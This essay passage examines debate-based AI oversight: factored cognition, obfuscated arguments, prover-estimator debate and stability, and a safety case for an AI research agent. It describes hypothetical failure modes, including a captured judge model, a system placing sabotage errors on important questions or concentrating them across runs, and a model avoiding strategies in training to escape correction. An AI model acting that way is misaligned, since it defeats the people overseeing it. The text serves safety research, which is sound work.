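In 2018, the research organisation Ought set out to test "factored cognition", the idea that people can solve hard problems by combining many short, separate contributions. In Saunders's example of what such a test would have to show, someone has 15 minutes to solve a problem from a mathematics textbook, and may delegate to others who don't know the material and have 15 minutes each with the book. A failure at this size would count against smaller pieces too, he notes, but a success would not show whether ten words at a time are enough.

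Ought later switched to "factored evaluation", in which people judge a finished answer piece by piece. Developers would then reward a model for answers that pass, rather than train it to imitate the people, as they would in factored cognition. This may be easier for the people, but it is less cautious than imitation.

Saunders quotes Christiano's account of an informal test of very small pieces. Two players argue about what a picture shows, and the judge may look at only one pixel. One player claims that it shows a cat because the ears are pointed, and supports this with claims about lines and angles until the two disagree about a single pixel. After three rounds, Christiano believed that the honest player could win quite easily, and that a tree could therefore classify images. Three rounds are little evidence, and pictures are unusually well suited to this test because every claim about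 them can be reduced to claims about pixels.

Christiano's game is a small case of *debate*, a training method in which two AI systems argue over an answer and a human judge decides who wins. According to *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, debate has made judges more accurate in experiments with human and AI debaters when the debaters had information that the judges lacked, but not when debaters and judges knew about the same amount. Most of these experiments used one reading-comprehension dataset and arguments only a few levels deep, so they provide little evidence about a tree of 10,000 steps.

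### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Debate divides work much as HCH does, but follows a single path through the tree. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of a large change to a computer program. A critic claims that one function returns a wrong value. The change's author traces the function step by step, and the critic disputes one call to a software library. They end up disagreeing about which version of the library is in use, which the judge can check without reading the program.

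This works only if the critic can find the flaw. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a huge number is prime. A quick test shows both debaters that it isn't, but neither can find its factors. The dishonest debater divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains one. At least one of these ten claims is false, but the critic can't tell which. Whichever range the critic picks, the dishonest debater divides it again. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, and it appeared without prompting in earlier experiments with people.

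In prover-estimator debate, the critic no longer has to find the flaw. The prover divides the claim into subclaims, and the estimator gives each a probability. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. They repeat this until they reach a question for the human judge, and the prover earns points for correctly predicting the estimator's errors. In the example, the estimator can be sure that the number isn't prime and give each range a 10 per cent chance of containing its smallest factor. These estimates are consistent, and the prover can't show that any of them is far off, because the prover doesn't know where the factor is either.

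Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover, with computation comparable to the prover's. They also prove that an honest prover can win, but only with an argument that is *stable*. An argument has stability factor K if, whenever each subclaim has a chance of at most e of being wrong, the conclusion has a chance of at most K × e of being wrong, however the errors coincide. (An earlier preprint defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and a revision of July 2026 corrects it.)

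The paper's example is a drug that two-thirds of studies find effective. To overturn the majority, an attacker must discredit a quarter of the favourable studies (a sixth of all the studies), so K is 4. One wrong step invalidates a 100-step proof, so there K is 100. The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, which makes it less useful but not less safe. For mathematics, the paper suggests having a computer check the proof instead.

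The 10,000-step case needs something close to stability. Suppose the route depends on 10,000 findings of equal weight, two-thirds of which favour the harbour, and the final count is done by a fixed rule, not an imitated step. Simulators would then have to falsify about 1,667 findings to change the route. If a random 1 per cent of findings are checked before anyone acts, the chance that the check misses every false one is about one in 19 million. Few important decisions are simple counts, but this example shows that some can be divided safely.

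Stability also reduces the number of debates needed for training. In the older protocol, a critic who picks one of ten subclaims at random in each of four rounds finds a single flaw once in 10,000 debates on average. In the new protocol, the number of debates needed for a useful signal grows with K⁴, which is 256 when K is 4. However, the estimator's computation includes a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims per round. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten.

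None of this protects against a captured judge, because the theorems take the human's judgements as given. If an imitator supplies those judgements, simulators can decide the last question of any debate they care about. The guarantees also hold only on average over questions. If training leaves one answer in 1,000 wrong, a patient simulator will try to make the error fall on an important question.

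### A setting that tolerates some errors

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* applies these ideas to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and replaces one or two weeks of human labour. It sends out something like a research paper, and the developers then reset the datacentre. The developers use debate to assess every action the agent takes and keep retraining it on the results.

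The sketch argues that sabotaging the research would take at least Z bad actions, and that the agent's error rate is too low for it to take that many in one run. Suppose a run has 10,000 actions, the error rate is 0.1 per cent and Z is 50. If errors were random, a run would contain about ten bad actions, and the chance of 50 would be below one in 10¹⁸. But the same average allows 10,000 bad actions over 1,000 runs, and a captured system could put 50 of them into each of 200 runs. The argument therefore needs a limit on errors in each run, not just on the average. Resets stop one run from passing messages to the next, but the sketch concedes that runs might coordinate without messages because they share the same system. Simulators with a fixed plan would coordinate this way automatically.

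In the sketch, the final paper is also higher-stakes than the actions before it, so a separate checker model debates it several times, and the developers use the paper only if it passes every time. If each debate independently missed a false paper one time in ten, all five debates in a row would miss it one time in 100,000. But if the judge is captured, the misses are not independent, and the false paper passes all five debates.

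That judge is a simulation of human judgement, and the sketch lists deliberate misrepresentation by the judge model as a way the argument could fail. It suggests testing whether the judge can deceive in this way, but leaves open whether such a test would work on a sufficiently capable judge. A more direct remedy for the final paper is to have real people give the verdicts. Each prover-estimator debate ends with a single question, so five debates need only five human answers. Simulators would then have no control over the verdicts, though people can still make mistakes that a debater might exploit.

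Even honest debaters could cause harm by choosing which true things to mention. The sketch warns about claims that are accurate but subtly misleading, which repeated debates about truth might not catch. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) raises the related concern that honest debaters can reveal information they shouldn't while arguing. Dividing an argument into small pieces adds another problem, because a debater could use one word in two senses in different subclaims, and a judge who sees only one subclaim wouldn't notice. Cross-examination would expose this by making the debater answer consistently across subclaims, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include it.

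The sketch concludes that its argument isn't strong with current techniques. Its largest gap is that there is no reliable way to show that a model hasn't avoided certain strategies during training to keep them from being reinforced or corrected. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects to alignment safety cases more generally. In safety-critical industries, engineers use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, whereas alignment researchers have mostly written theirs to justify a system that already exists. Following the engineers' practice for work divided into thousands of steps would mean estimating Z while the developers are still deciding how to divide the work and can still change which steps are decisive.
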